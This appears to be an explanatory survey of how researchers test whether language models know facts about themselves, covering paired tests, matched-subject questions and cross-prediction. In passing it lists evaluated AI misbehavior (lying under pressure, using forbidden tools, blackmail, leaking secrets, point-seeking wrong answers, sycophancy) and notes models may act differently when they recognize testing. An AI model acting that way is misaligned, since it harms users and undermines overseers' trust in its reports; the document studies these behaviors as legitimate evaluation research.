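# Separating self-knowledge from general capability and instruction-following in paired tests of language models

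## What is a paired test of self-knowledge, and what else can raise its score?

A large language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. People sometimes ask a model about itself, such as when its training data ends, how often it gets long multiplications wrong, or whether it would drop a correct answer if a user objected. In this research, self-knowledge means whatever lets a model answer such questions correctly and act accordingly; the term does not imply consciousness. Developers cannot test a model in every situation it will meet after deployment, so an accurate self-description would be useful to them. A model that recognizes the limits of its knowledge can also warn its users.

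A paired test checks whether a model can state a self-fact, meaning a checkable fact about the model itself, and whether it acts on that fact. The verbal half asks for the fact, and the behavioral half sets a task that the model can do well only by using it. Testers measure both because what a model says about itself can differ from what it does. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave several models multiple-choice questions about 2,226 dated U.S. financial facts, such as the inflation rate in a given month, and separately asked whether they knew the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of the facts that counted toward its score but claimed to know only 38% of the full set, so its claims alone badly understated what it could answer.

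Agreement between the two halves is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it appears, because several other abilities affect how the model does on both halves.

### The two halves, step by step

Suppose a model's training data ends in June 2025. The verbal half of the test is the question "When does your training data end?", and the right answer is June 2025. The behavioral half is the instruction "reply in French if your training data ends before 2026, otherwise in English", and the right reply is in French.

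| Step | Verbal half | Behavioral half | Self-knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the question | Recognize a request for a date | Recognize a condition and two possible languages | No |
| Having the fact | Hold "June 2025" as the end of some model's data | The same | Yes |
| Applying it to oneself | Take that model to be the one now answering | The same | Yes |
| Inferring | Almost nothing to infer | June 2025 falls before 2026, so the condition holds, so French | No |
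| Producing the required form | Write a date | Write the reply in French | No |

Of these steps, only having the fact and applying it to oneself are self-knowledge. They are separate because a model may have learned in training that a product with a certain name has data up to June 2025 without connecting that name to itself. The other steps are reading comprehension, comparing dates and writing French, which a model also needs for many tasks unrelated to itself.

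A pass on this single item is weak evidence of self-knowledge. A model choosing at random between the two languages would pass half the time, and a model with a false belief about itself can pass too. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked more than thirty models for their cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. It compared their answers with the developers' dates and with the point where each model's accuracy on 1,713 questions about news events dropped. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, but its developer, OpenAI, gives July 2024, and its accuracy dropped in September 2023. If gpt-oss-120b acted on its answer in the French task, it would reply in French and the tester would mark it correct.

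Varying the year helps. Suppose the tester runs the instruction on the invented model four times, using 2024, 2025, 2026 and 2027. The correct replies are English, English, French and French. A model that treats its data as ending in 2021 replies in French all four times and gets two right, the same score as a model that always replies in English.

The self-fact needs a fixed definition before anyone scores the test. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer's cutoff date may cover only the main training text, while data from later stages of training adds a little information from after that date. Accuracy can also drop at more than one date. Pęzik and colleagues found drops in February 2023 and December 2024 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. For the invented model, June 2025 is the date of the latest text of any kind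 used in training.

### Four rival explanations of a high score

General capability, the broad skill that makes a model good at most tasks, covers every step in the table except self-knowledge. It can make scores on the two halves of the test rise together, as in this invented example. Suppose three models all get through the self-knowledge steps 60% of the time, but get through the other steps in the verbal half 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. The behavioral half is more demanding, so suppose each model has to get through the other steps twice there, with the same chance of success each time. Ignoring lucky guesses, the verbal scores are 30%, 42% and 54%, and the behavioral scores are 15%, 29% and 49%. A tester who looked only at the correlation between the halves would credit self-knowledge, even though the three models have the same amount of it.

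Scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tests of what models know about themselves and their circumstances, correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. An evidence review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), treats this as a reason to doubt that the dataset measures situational awareness specifically. The correlation alone is not conclusive, since more capable models may also have more self-knowledge.

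A model can also succeed by using general knowledge of AI assistants. Suppose the invented model has no information about its own training, but its training data included plenty about other assistants and its prompt gives today's date. It can infer that an assistant in use now probably has data ending about a year ago, answer "mid-2025", and reply in French. The two answers agree because they come from the same generic guess. Over a longer list of facts about itself, the model's answers would keep agreeing wherever it draws on the same stereotype.

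Blandfort and Pawar (2026) provide direct evidence for this explanation in *Strangers to Themselves*. They showed models the exact questions from nine behavioral evaluations and asked them to predict how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer under pressure. The average correlation between predicted and measured rates was +0.24. When the same question was about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself, the correlation was +0.28, a difference well within the margin of error.

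Shared difficulty comes from the items, and it matters most when the self-fact is an error rate and the test covers many subjects. Suppose nearly all models get 5% of geography questions wrong, 10% of biology questions, 40% of formal logic questions and 60% of abstract algebra questions. A model that judges each question by how hard it looks will correctly predict that it makes more errors in algebra than in geography. If the behavioral half lets it skip questions, it will also be more cautious in the subjects where it makes more errors. Its stated and enacted self-knowledge will then agree from item to item, even though the same predictions would fit almost any other model.

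How much room this leaves for knowledge about one particular model depends on the behavior. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that the model-specific share of the reliably measurable variation was about 0.04 on the evaluation that scored correct answers by subject, and reached about 0.97 on tests of whether tool-using agents keep to a policy. These are rough upper estimates that shift with the set of models compared, but the contrast is large enough to guide the choice of items. The French task has a similar problem. When the year is 2040, any model in use today would be right to answer in French, and an item that every model passes cannot distinguish between them.

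A model can also score well by always giving the most common answer. In the financial test, "unchanged" was the correct description of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decision in 78% of months, so a model that always gave that answer would score 78%. Qian and colleagues therefore averaged the accuracies for rises, cuts and unchanged months, which lowers that model's score to one third.

Skill at following instructions most visibly affects the behavioral half. The model has to switch languages when a condition is met, and it may know the fact well but still reply in English because the user wrote in English. Testers can see how much of the score depends on this skill alone by adding "your training data ends in June 2025" to the prompt and rerunning the task. Differences in this skill can also make scores on the two halves correlate across models. Suppose two models are each right in 80%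 of their scorable replies, and unscorable replies count as wrong. If one model keeps to the required form 95% of the time in both halves and the other 60%, the first scores 76% on each half and the second 48%.

Instructions can also change the verbal half of the test. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if on a date before the event in question, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy only went from 76% to 75%. The model could still give the answers but had stopped claiming to know them, so a tester who treated these claims as a measure of self-knowledge would have measured compliance with the prompt. Among small models, several with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters often picked the first option regardless of the question, so a low score from such a model is very little evidence of what it knows.

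### Three claims that a score may support

The weakest claim is that the model has true beliefs about itself, where "belief" means only a stable tendency to state something and act on it. This claim holds for the invented model if it answers June 2025 under several wordings and switches language at the right year. A test of this claim only has to rule out luck, fixed habits and hints in the prompt. General knowledge of AI assistants is not a problem, because a model that uses it to work out a fact about itself still has a true belief about itself.

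Specificity is a stricter requirement because the belief must depend on which model holds it. If the developer has a sister model with training data up to December 2024, each model should give its own cutoff date, whereas a stereotype about assistants would lead both to give the same one. General knowledge and shared difficulty are the main threats to a claim of specificity.

Privileged access is the strongest claim. It means that the model can use information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence cannot. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) use a thermometer example to show what weaker cases lack. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the reading when he wakes. He then reports that he has a fever. The report is true and about himself, but anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.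 Their definition therefore requires a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than a third party could obtain it by any process using the same amount of computation or less.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines a strict form without reference to how much computation an observer needs. It requires that an observer who has only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover the quantity, while the model can, because its internal states encode it. The paper's human example is hunger, which a person feels directly and others must infer from expressions, words or measurements. The two definitions could differ on a quantity that an observer can work out from the text only with a great deal of computation.

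A model's training cutoff is a poor fact for testing this claim under either definition. If the developer publishes the date and the model learned it from that announcement, a perfect score on both halves would show a true and specific belief that any reader of the announcement could share. Tests of privileged access need facts that are harder to look up, and another predictor to compare the model with. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared a model's predictions of its own behavior with those of a second model trained on records of that behavior, and found the first more accurate. Other experiments have found no such advantage, and an overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the overall results mixed.

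### Where the outside observer comes from

Psychologists made this comparison with people half a century ago. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the process behind their judgments, and explain them using everyday theories about what causes what. In one of their studies, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later named a detergent, among other things. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the answers they hinted at, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. When asked for their reasons, the students almost never mentioned the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

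The researchers then described the study to people who had not taken part and asked how likely each pair was to affect each answer. These observers' guesses correlated positively with the students' own reports, but both correlated slightly negatively with the true effects.

Some ties were at a higher level of accuracy. Nisbett and Bellows had women read a job applicant's file in which five details varied, including her looks, her grades and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how each detail had influenced them, while observers without the file guessed the influences. For ratings of how likable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed, the readers' reports correlated with the true effects at −.31, .14 and .11, and the observers did about as well. For ratings of her intelligence, the correlations were .94 for the readers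 and .98 for the observers. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a new criterion, that awareness requires a verbal report "which exceeds in accuracy that obtained from observers". They also proposed asking professionals how an average colleague weighs the evidence, and counting only what their reports about themselves add. Asking a language model about AI agents in general applies the same idea.

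The job-applicant study is weak evidence for such a strict rule. Each correlation rests on five details and on group averages, which hide anything peculiar to one person's thinking. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), a reply to the original paper, objects that treating similarity between observers and subjects as evidence that subjects lack access confounds the test. In the intelligence ratings, for example, a reader who could observe her own reasoning would still tie with an observer if common sense happened to be right. A tie at .94 and .98 therefore neither proves privileged access nor counts against it, though a tie near zero does show that the reports are poor, whatever their source.

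Nisbett and Wilson also limited their thesis to mental processes. They granted that people know many private facts better than observers do, such as their personal history, their sensations and what they are attending to. A language model's training cutoff is more like personal history than like a reason for choosing a detergent, so the human findings do not predict how well the model will report it, but the comparison with an observer still applies.

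## Does a model answer better about itself than about matched subjects?

A tester can approximate an outside observer by asking the same model about a different subject, such as another model or AI assistants in general. The question is a matched item when it has the same form, reasoning steps and answer options as the question about the model itself. If the model answers just as well about the other subject, its good answers about itself may come from the same sources.

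Without matched items, we cannot tell where a model's correct answer about itself comes from. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) compares what models report about themselves, such as whether an edit to the prompt would change their answer, with what they then do. In one example, two models report that an edit would make no difference, but it changes the answer from 623 to 622. A correct report could come from access to internal states, cues in the prompt or general knowledge of language models, and the benchmark does not distinguish among these.

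### Four ways to change the subject

The invented model from the French task, here called Alder, has training data that ends in June 2025, while that of its sister model, Birch, ends in December 2024. Suppose the self-item is "Does your training data include text from after March 2025?" Alder's correct answer is yes. The tester can change the subject of this question in four ways.

| New subject | Question | Right answer | Rival explanation under test |
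|---|---|---|---|
| Another named model | Does Birch's training data include text from after March 2025? | No | Alder knows published facts about AI products, or gives one date for all of them |
| AI assistants in general | Does a typical AI assistant's training data include text from after March 2025? | Yes, going by Alder's own date | A stereotype of assistants is enough |
| The tested model, by name | Does Alder's training data include text from after March 2025? | Yes | Alder knows a fact about a product without connecting it to itself |
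| An ordinary fact | Does this almanac, which went to press in January 2025, cover events from after March 2025? (with the press date left out) | No | Alder is good at recalling and comparing dates |

Asking a model about another named model can show whether it gives the same answer for every model. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, GPT-4o said its knowledge cutoff was October 2023, which matches the date OpenAI gives. At least four models from other developers also said October 2023, including Grok-3, although xAI lists its cutoff as November 2024. If GPT-4o answered October 2023 for every model, it would be right about itself but wrong about models with different cutoffs.

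Models can describe themselves differently from one another and still be wrong about themselves. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models gave distinct self-descriptions, but human raters rarely confirmed them. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while the raters judged it the most guarded of the nine models they compared.

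"A typical AI assistant" has no single cutoff date, so the tester scores the answer to the generic-subject question against Alder's own date. This measures how well someone who knew nothing specific about Alder could answer by relying on a stereotype.

Asking about the tested model by name, rather than as "you", tests whether it has a fact without also testing whether it applies that fact to itself. Some models do not reliably identify themselves. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash "Which version of Claude are you?" Both answered that they were Claude 2.0, a model made by Anthropic. The researchers attribute these answers to the lack of a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. On the public website, those instructions probably begin by telling the model its name. Such a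 model could answer many questions about "GPT-4o" correctly and still fail every question that begins with "you". Testers should therefore use the same system prompt for every item and report whether it names the model.

The almanac question involves no AI system. If Alder scores 95% on such questions and 60% on self-items, poor reasoning cannot explain its lower score on self-items. If it scores 80% on both, recall and date comparison may limit both scores.

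### What has to match

Familiarity is the hardest property to match. Most public text about Alder appears after its launch, too late to be in its training data. Birch is older, so Alder's training data may include text about it. Alder could then answer better about Birch than about itself because its training data covers Birch more. When a developer publishes the training text, a tester can count how often each fact occurs in it. Otherwise, the tester can put both sets of questions to several unrelated models. If they score 70% on yes-or-no questions about Birch and 52% on those about Alder, public text probably covers Birch better, although the unrelated models may have been trained on different text from Alder.

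The number of inference steps is easier to check. The tester asks the questions again with the relevant dates in every prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall anything. Scores on the two sets should then be nearly equal. If Alder scores 98% on self-items and 88% on the almanac questions, the almanac questions are harder to reason through, and the original comparison was unfair.

The self-items and matched items must have the same number, order and form of answer options, and the same base rate, meaning how often each answer is right. Suppose "yes" is right for 80% of the self-items but only 50% of the matched items. A model that always says "yes" would then score 30 points higher on the self-items, even though this requires no knowledge. To detect this, the tester can calculate what always choosing each option would score on each set.

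Even when all of this matches, a question's wording can reveal the answer. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) examines how well models predict their own false answers and how much of that success comes from cues in the question. With these cues controlled for, the model's own contribution is substantially smaller than earlier studies reported.

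Finally, both sets must define a cutoff in the same way. *FinCutBench* (2026) lists two official cutoffs for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for training data. If asked whether it knows about events from April 2025, the model could fairly answer no by the first date or yes by the second.

### How 80% can shrink to a 5-point difference

Suppose a tester writes 200 yes-or-no questions about a model, Alder, covering its training data, the longest prompt it accepts and its error rates. The tester also writes a matching version of each question about another model, Birch. "Yes" is the right answer to half the questions in each set. Alder answers 160 of the questions about itself correctly, or 80%. The 30-point margin over the 50% expected from guessing looks like self-knowledge.

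Alder also gets 150 of the questions about Birch right, or 75%. So 25 of the 30 points it scores above chance on questions about itself do not depend on Alder being the subject, and it does 5 points better on those questions than on the ones about Birch.

Even that difference is uncertain. If the two sets of questions were independent samples, the 95% interval (the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data) would run from about −3 to +13 points. Analyzing the questions as pairs narrows the interval. Suppose Alder answers both questions correctly in 140 pairs, only the one about itself in 20, only the one about Birch in 10, and neither in 30. The interval then runs from just below zero to about +10 points, so the tester still cannot rule out zero difference.

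Alder's answers about itself may still be true and specific despite the shrinkage. In many pairs the right answers differ between the twins, as they do for March 2025, and a model that gets both right has specific knowledge of each twin. The comparison with Birch tests a stronger claim, that Alder has more knowledge of itself than of a comparable model. The generic-subject question would test specificity. If answers to it scored 60% against Alder's facts, a stereotype would account for 10 of the 30 points above chance and leave 20 unexplained.

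### How Blandfort and Pawar measured self-prediction

Published facts such as cutoff dates are easy for any model to learn about any other. How often a model gives in to pressure or breaks a rule is harder to look up, and Blandfort and Pawar applied the generic-subject question to behavior of this kind. Their nine evaluations cover:

- favoring one demographic group over another in decisions such as loans and parole
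- answering academic exam questions correctly
- abandoning a correct answer when a user objects
- choosing an exam answer that the model takes to be wrong because it earns more points
- lying under pressure
- using a forbidden tool under escalating pressure
- breaking an airline's rules while serving its customers
- handing those customers over to a human employee
- blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die when the model's goal is under threat

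Each evaluation was divided into conditions, and a rate was measured for each. In the test of whether a model gives in to a user, a condition is an exam subject, such as geography, and the rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons. A prediction method estimates these rates. Its main score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which is high when the method predicts higher rates for the conditions where the behavior is more common.

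The twelve entries in the pool came from only nine models. Six small and mid-sized models account for one entry each, and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) account for two each, one with reasoning before the answer and one without.

Fifteen prediction methods differed in what information they used and which model they asked about. Some gave the model only a description of the situation, some added its measured rates in other conditions, and some showed it the exact test questions. Others sampled its behavior in newly written scenarios, or did not query the model at all and used only the other models in the pool. Blandfort and Pawar tuned the settings on some of the conditions and then froze them, to avoid choosing wordings that happened to favor a method. They wrote down their main predictions before scoring the remaining conditions, the frozen test split,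 once. The exam subjects were divided into 34 for tuning and 23 for the test.

A low correlation can also come from noisy measurements, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated a noise ceiling for each model on each evaluation. Suppose a model abandons about 30% of its correct answers, and its true rates vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 15 points. Measuring each rate on 20 answers adds random error of about 10.2 points. The share of the measured variation that is real is then 15² / (15² + 10.2²), or about 0.68. Its square root, 0.83, is the highest correlation we could expect even from a perfect predictor. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this share by simulating repeated measurements, and dropped a model's results on an evaluation when the share fell below one half.

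They also use the ceiling to estimate how much of a behavior is specific to one model. They correlate the model's rates with the average rates of the other models, divide by the ceiling, square the result and subtract it from one. With a correlation of 0.60 and a ceiling of 0.83, the model-specific share is 1 − (0.60/0.83)², or about 0.48. The share was lowest for exam accuracy and about 0.10 for choosing wrong answers that earn more points, so failing to find self-knowledge in those two cases is weak evidence against it. The share was about 0.76 for demographic favoritism and 0.62 for using forbidden tools, where a model that knew its own habits could have reported much more that was specific to it.

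### What changing the subject did to accuracy

The table shows average correlations on the frozen test split. The information is the same across each row, while the columns differ in who the question is about or who answers it.

| Information given | The model about itself | The model about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves | One fixed outside model about the target |
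|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 | not tested |
| Measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | not tested | not tested | +0.28 |
| Exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 | not tested |

Direct self-report, the top left entry, gave almost no information about which conditions were riskier, partly because models often gave the same answer to everything. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would abandon 0% of its correct answers in every exam subject, and a constant prediction is scored as a correlation of zero. After it saw the exact questions, its predictions correlated with its behavior at +0.20, compared with +0.37 for the average behavior of the other models.

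Predictions improved when models were given the exact questions, but the generic-subject question then did just as well as the question about the model itself. The paired difference (self minus generic) was −0.03, with an interval from −0.10 to +0.03, so any advantage of the self-question was probably small.

The two questions were not perfectly matched, because the generic one came with an extra introduction and both described the situation as happening to "you". Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the descriptions in the third person and varied only the subject of the final question, which was either how often "you" would change the answer or how often a typical capable AI assistant would. With the exact test questions in view, the correlations were +0.37 for "you" and +0.38 for the typical assistant. With only a description, they were +0.07 and +0.06. This second tie is weak evidence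 because both predictions were nearly useless, so the comparison with the exact questions makes the stronger case. Both comparisons used the six smaller models and the tuning conditions.

Other models' answers about themselves predicted the target model's behavior better than its own answers did, with a correlation of +0.35. Part of that lead may come from averaging, since the errors of several predictors partly cancel. A fairer comparison scores each model's predictions separately against its own behavior and against every other model's. The correlations were +0.27 with its own behavior and +0.25 with other models' behavior, a self-advantage of +0.02. On the tuning conditions, the advantage was concentrated in exam accuracy and forbidden tools, but on the test split it almost disappeared for exam accuracy and turned negative for forbidden tools.

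The two airline evaluations are an exception to the averages. Answers about the model itself reached correlations of +0.11 and +0.22, while generic answers reached −0.09 and +0.02. Models differ a lot on these behaviors, so self-knowledge should show up here. But each correlation rests on only seven conditions, and other models' answers did about as well as the target's own, at +0.24 and +0.21. Wording the question about the model itself may have made it easier to answer without drawing on anything specific to that model.

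Self-predictions based on the exact questions still had a small correlation with behavior (+0.12, interval +0.05 to +0.20) after a demanding control that removed what the average behavior of the other models already predicts. Most of this correlation came from demographic favoritism and giving in to users. Blandfort and Pawar treat such a remaining correlation as necessary for self-knowledge but not sufficient, because a model could also produce it by picking up something in the test questions that the average behavior of this pool does not reflect.

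### Why naming the self makes the answer more flattering

Changing the subject of the question had a clearer effect on the level of the answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models with only a description of the situation predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent (interval 11 to 19 points). When they saw the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models with only the description predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves, so a general habit of giving low numbers would not explain both results.

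With the published wording, 72% of individual self-reports were also exactly zero, compared with 49% of the generic ones. A model asked "would you" tended to state a policy, such as that it would not do this, while the same model was more likely to estimate a frequency when asked about a typical assistant.

Asking about a generic subject removes much of this flattering bias, but the answers are not always more accurate. Models given only a description underestimated how often they chose wrong answers that earn more points by an average of 2 points, while their estimates for a generic agent averaged 31 points above their own measured rates. Across all nine evaluations, the typical error was about the same size, at 25 points for self-reports and 27 for generic estimates. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is descriptive, although they had correctly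 predicted that self-reports would understate the measured rates.

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) found that 24 models described themselves as 77.5% altruistic on average but acted altruistically 65.6% of the time. Without the models' answers to the same question about AI assistants in general, this gap of about 12 points could mean that they overrate all AI systems or that they rate themselves more favorably than others.

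Experiments on identity suggest that a model may favor whichever model it takes itself to be. Lehr and colleagues gave models two names and a list of good and bad words, and asked them to pair each word with one of the names. GPT-4o favored its own name over Gemini's in 98% of its choices on the public website, but in only 53% through the API, where it lacked a reliable identity. The API figure rose to 94% when the system prompt told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2% when the prompt told it that it was Gemini. Word associations are not predictions of behavior, but if a model's answers become more flattering when the question is about itself, the shift may come from the word "you" rather than from any fact about the model.

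### Larger models and models trained on their own record

Scale did not detectably improve self-knowledge. On the four written evaluations where Blandfort and Pawar could compare the groups, the correlation between self-reports and behavior was only 0.02 higher for frontier models than for smaller ones. When the models could see the exact questions, the average correlations were +0.36 for frontier models and +0.32 for smaller ones. The interval around the self-report difference, from −0.12 to +0.17, is too wide to exclude a worthwhile improvement. Across all twelve entries, models with higher exam accuracy tended to give more accurate self-reports (a correlation of +0.48), though a pool this small could show such a trend by chance. The null result for scale is much less secure than the finding that the self-question and the generic question tied.

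Training can teach a model to predict itself, but it also changes the behavior being predicted. Blandfort and Pawar further trained four models on records of their own answers to a separate set of yes-or-no questions. Each model then predicted how much its tendency to affirm a behavior depended on whether the affirmative answer was "yes" or "no". All four became better at this. But because a model's answers and its descriptions of them depend on the same weights, teaching the models to describe their answers also changed how they answered.

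After this training, the predictions of Qwen2.5-72B correlated at +0.95 with its behavior before training and at +0.85 with its new behavior. Using only the old measurements would have overstated how accurately it predicted its current behavior. The size and direction of this gap varied by model. Gemma-4-31B barely changed, and its predictions fit both sets of measurements about equally well. Llama-3.3-70B changed most, yet its predictions fit its new behavior (+0.93) better than its old behavior (+0.74). Testers therefore need to measure behavior again after each round of training.

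The models also learned a narrow skill. When Blandfort and Pawar instead trained Llama to predict features of its next reply, such as the second word, its accuracy on new prompts rose from 46% to 74%, but its self-reports about broader tendencies hardly changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. *Looking Inward* also trained models to predict features of their replies, so their success does not imply that they know their broader tendencies.

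### How far the null results reach

The estimates depend on which models are in the pool. If Blandfort and Pawar had added several close relatives of one model, the average of the others would have resembled that model more closely, and its model-specific share would have fallen even though its behavior had not changed. They reduced this problem by not using the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same model to predict each other.

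Floor effects are a larger problem for the frontier models. In nine of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation, the model never showed the behavior in any test condition, so the combination was excluded because there was no variation to predict. Eight of the nine involved frontier models. For example, GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool in the ten test conditions. It correctly reported that it would never do so, but a correlation cannot capture that accuracy. However, every other model in the pool also said it would never use a forbidden tool, including those that did, so GPT-5.5's correct answer may not reflect self-knowledge. The models may also have recognized that they were being tested, in which case a rate of zero might not hold after deployment.

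The results are strongest for single exchanges. In the agent evaluations, the model had to forecast a long interaction from the opening situation alone, which is difficult even for a predictor with good self-knowledge. Three of the thirteen claims that Blandfort and Pawar had fixed in advance also failed on the test split. One was that frontier models' self-reports were better by less than 0.05, which the interval was too wide to support.

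### Does the model know itself through others, or others through itself?

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that self-descriptions mostly express a shared picture of AI assistants, which models learn from text. The tie between self-questions and generic-subject questions does not establish this by itself. A model might answer a question about assistants in general by predicting its own behavior and generalizing to other assistants. The generic-subject question would then be another way of asking about the model itself, so the tie would not count against self-knowledge.

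*People will agree what I think* (2024) investigates whether language models show the false consensus effect, the human tendency to overestimate how many people agree with oneself. *Looking Inward* proposes that a model answers questions about its own behavior by self-simulation, internally computing its reply and then reading off the relevant property. A model could do the same when asked about someone else, which might explain a false consensus effect.

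Some evidence suggests that models project their own ability onto other models. In a side experiment on the tuning conditions, Blandfort and Pawar showed six models the exact exam questions and asked how well particular models, identified by name, would do. Predictions about the model's own name correlated with its accuracy at +0.41, and predictions about other models correlated with those models' accuracy at +0.21. This difference is not clear evidence of self-knowledge, because the predictions about other models correlated more strongly, at +0.28, with the accuracy of the model making them. Reading a question seems to involve some of the processing needed to answer it, and the result affects the prediction whichever model it is about.

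Projection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If models mainly consulted their own case, their answers should fit their own behavior clearly better than other models' behavior wherever the two differ, but the overall advantage was only +0.02. Using a different kind of task, *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) found that recent models answering without written reasoning matched or exceeded people at modeling others' mental states, but not at modeling their own. That is also hard to explain if models understand others only by consulting themselves, though some reached human level on both when they could reason in writing.

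We also have reason to expect a model's knowledge of itself to come from outside. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) contrasts models with people, who have long experience of their own behavior. A model's training text contains little about how that model would act in a given scenario, and the model does not learn from its actions after training. This argument is weaker when the model is shown the exact test question, because it can then process the question without relying on a record of its past behavior.

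A tester can distinguish projection from stereotyping only where the model behaves differently from other assistants. Suppose Alder abandons 40% of its correct answers in chemistry and other assistants abandon 15%. If Alder predicts 40% for both itself and assistants in general, it is probably projecting its own behavior onto the others. If it predicts 15% for both, it is probably applying a stereotype of assistants to itself. Where Alder and the others all abandon 15%, projection and stereotyping produce the same pair of answers, so asking about assistants in general cannot distinguish them.

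## Can another model predict the target as well as the target predicts itself?

In cross-prediction, a second model predicts the target model's behavior, and the tester compares the second model's accuracy with the target's accuracy in predicting itself. The target's lead is its self-prediction advantage. If the target has privileged access, it should beat an outside model that has the same evidence. The tester keeps the subject fixed and changes the predictor because asking one model about different subjects leaves open whether it uses knowledge of itself to predict the others.

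Blandfort and Pawar found that models without special training had almost no advantage over other models in predicting themselves. The best-known positive result comes from models that researchers first trained to predict themselves.

### How the 2024 experiment worked

That result appeared in October 2024 in *Looking Inward*, which tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The procedure had five steps:

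1. The researchers gave the target a prompt and recorded its most likely reply. For example, it might complete "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd".
2. They turned the reply into a question about one of its properties. The question asked the model to suppose it had received that prompt and to give the second character of its reply. The right answer is "i".
3. They trained the target on 30,000 such questions and answers, using six datasets. The paper calls the trained target M1.
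4. They trained a different model, M2, on the same number and mix of records of M1's behavior.
5. They tested M1 and M2 on six other datasets and scored both against M1's actual replies.

The questions ask for a property of the reply because a model asked to predict its whole reply could ignore the words around the prompt and just answer the prompt. Testing uses the same properties as training but new material. A model that practiced on sentences from Wikipedia might have to predict the second character of the next animal it would add to a list. Neither model could reason in writing before it answered.

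M1's replies change slightly after it is trained to predict itself. The researchers therefore trained M2 on the replies M1 gave after this training, while M1 had learned from its earlier replies. If this difference matters, it should favor M2.

Before training, the models predicted themselves about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself on the new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 70B reached 48.5% when predicting itself, about 17 points higher than the 31.8% GPT-4o reached when predicting Llama, even though GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. GPT-4 also had a clear advantage in predicting itself, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points.

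More training did not help GPT-4o catch up, as its accuracy about Llama leveled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples. The researchers also checked whether training had made M1's replies more uniform, and so easier for M1 to predict. The results held on prompts chosen so that the trained and untrained models gave equally varied replies.

The trained models also learned to predict how often each answer would occur, although their training examples recorded only the most likely answer. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is then "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. On a test of this kind, the average error in Llama's predicted proportions fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after it trained on its own behavior, while cross-prediction training reduced the error only to 21.3. Llama's improvement was smaller for other properties, so the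 animal test shows close to the largest effect.

### Do predictions follow a change in behavior?

In a second experiment, the researchers took GPT-4o after it had learned to predict itself and changed its behavior by training it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about hypothetical behavior. This also changed GPT-4o's replies to prompts outside the new training set. On prompts where its reply had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%.

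A model that had only memorized its earlier habits should have kept predicting the old behavior. However, the evidence is indirect because it rests on the assumption that an outside model given the same 1,000 replies could not have predicted how GPT-4o would change elsewhere. Results were similar for GPT-4 and weaker for GPT-3.5.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues found a similar effect in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B (*Introspective Coupling*, 2026). They trained it to say whether its answer would change if a cue, such as a hint attached to an exam question, were removed from the prompt. All the training labels described the model as it was before training. Its behavior then drifted slightly, so the old labels no longer matched what it did on some test items. On those items, its explanations agreed with its current behavior 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral judgments of Reddit posts and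 63% for refusals of user requests.

The researchers ruled out the possibility that the new behavior was easier for any outside model to learn. But the effect depended on a training penalty that kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones. Without the penalty, the model's explanations fit its old behavior better than its new behavior.

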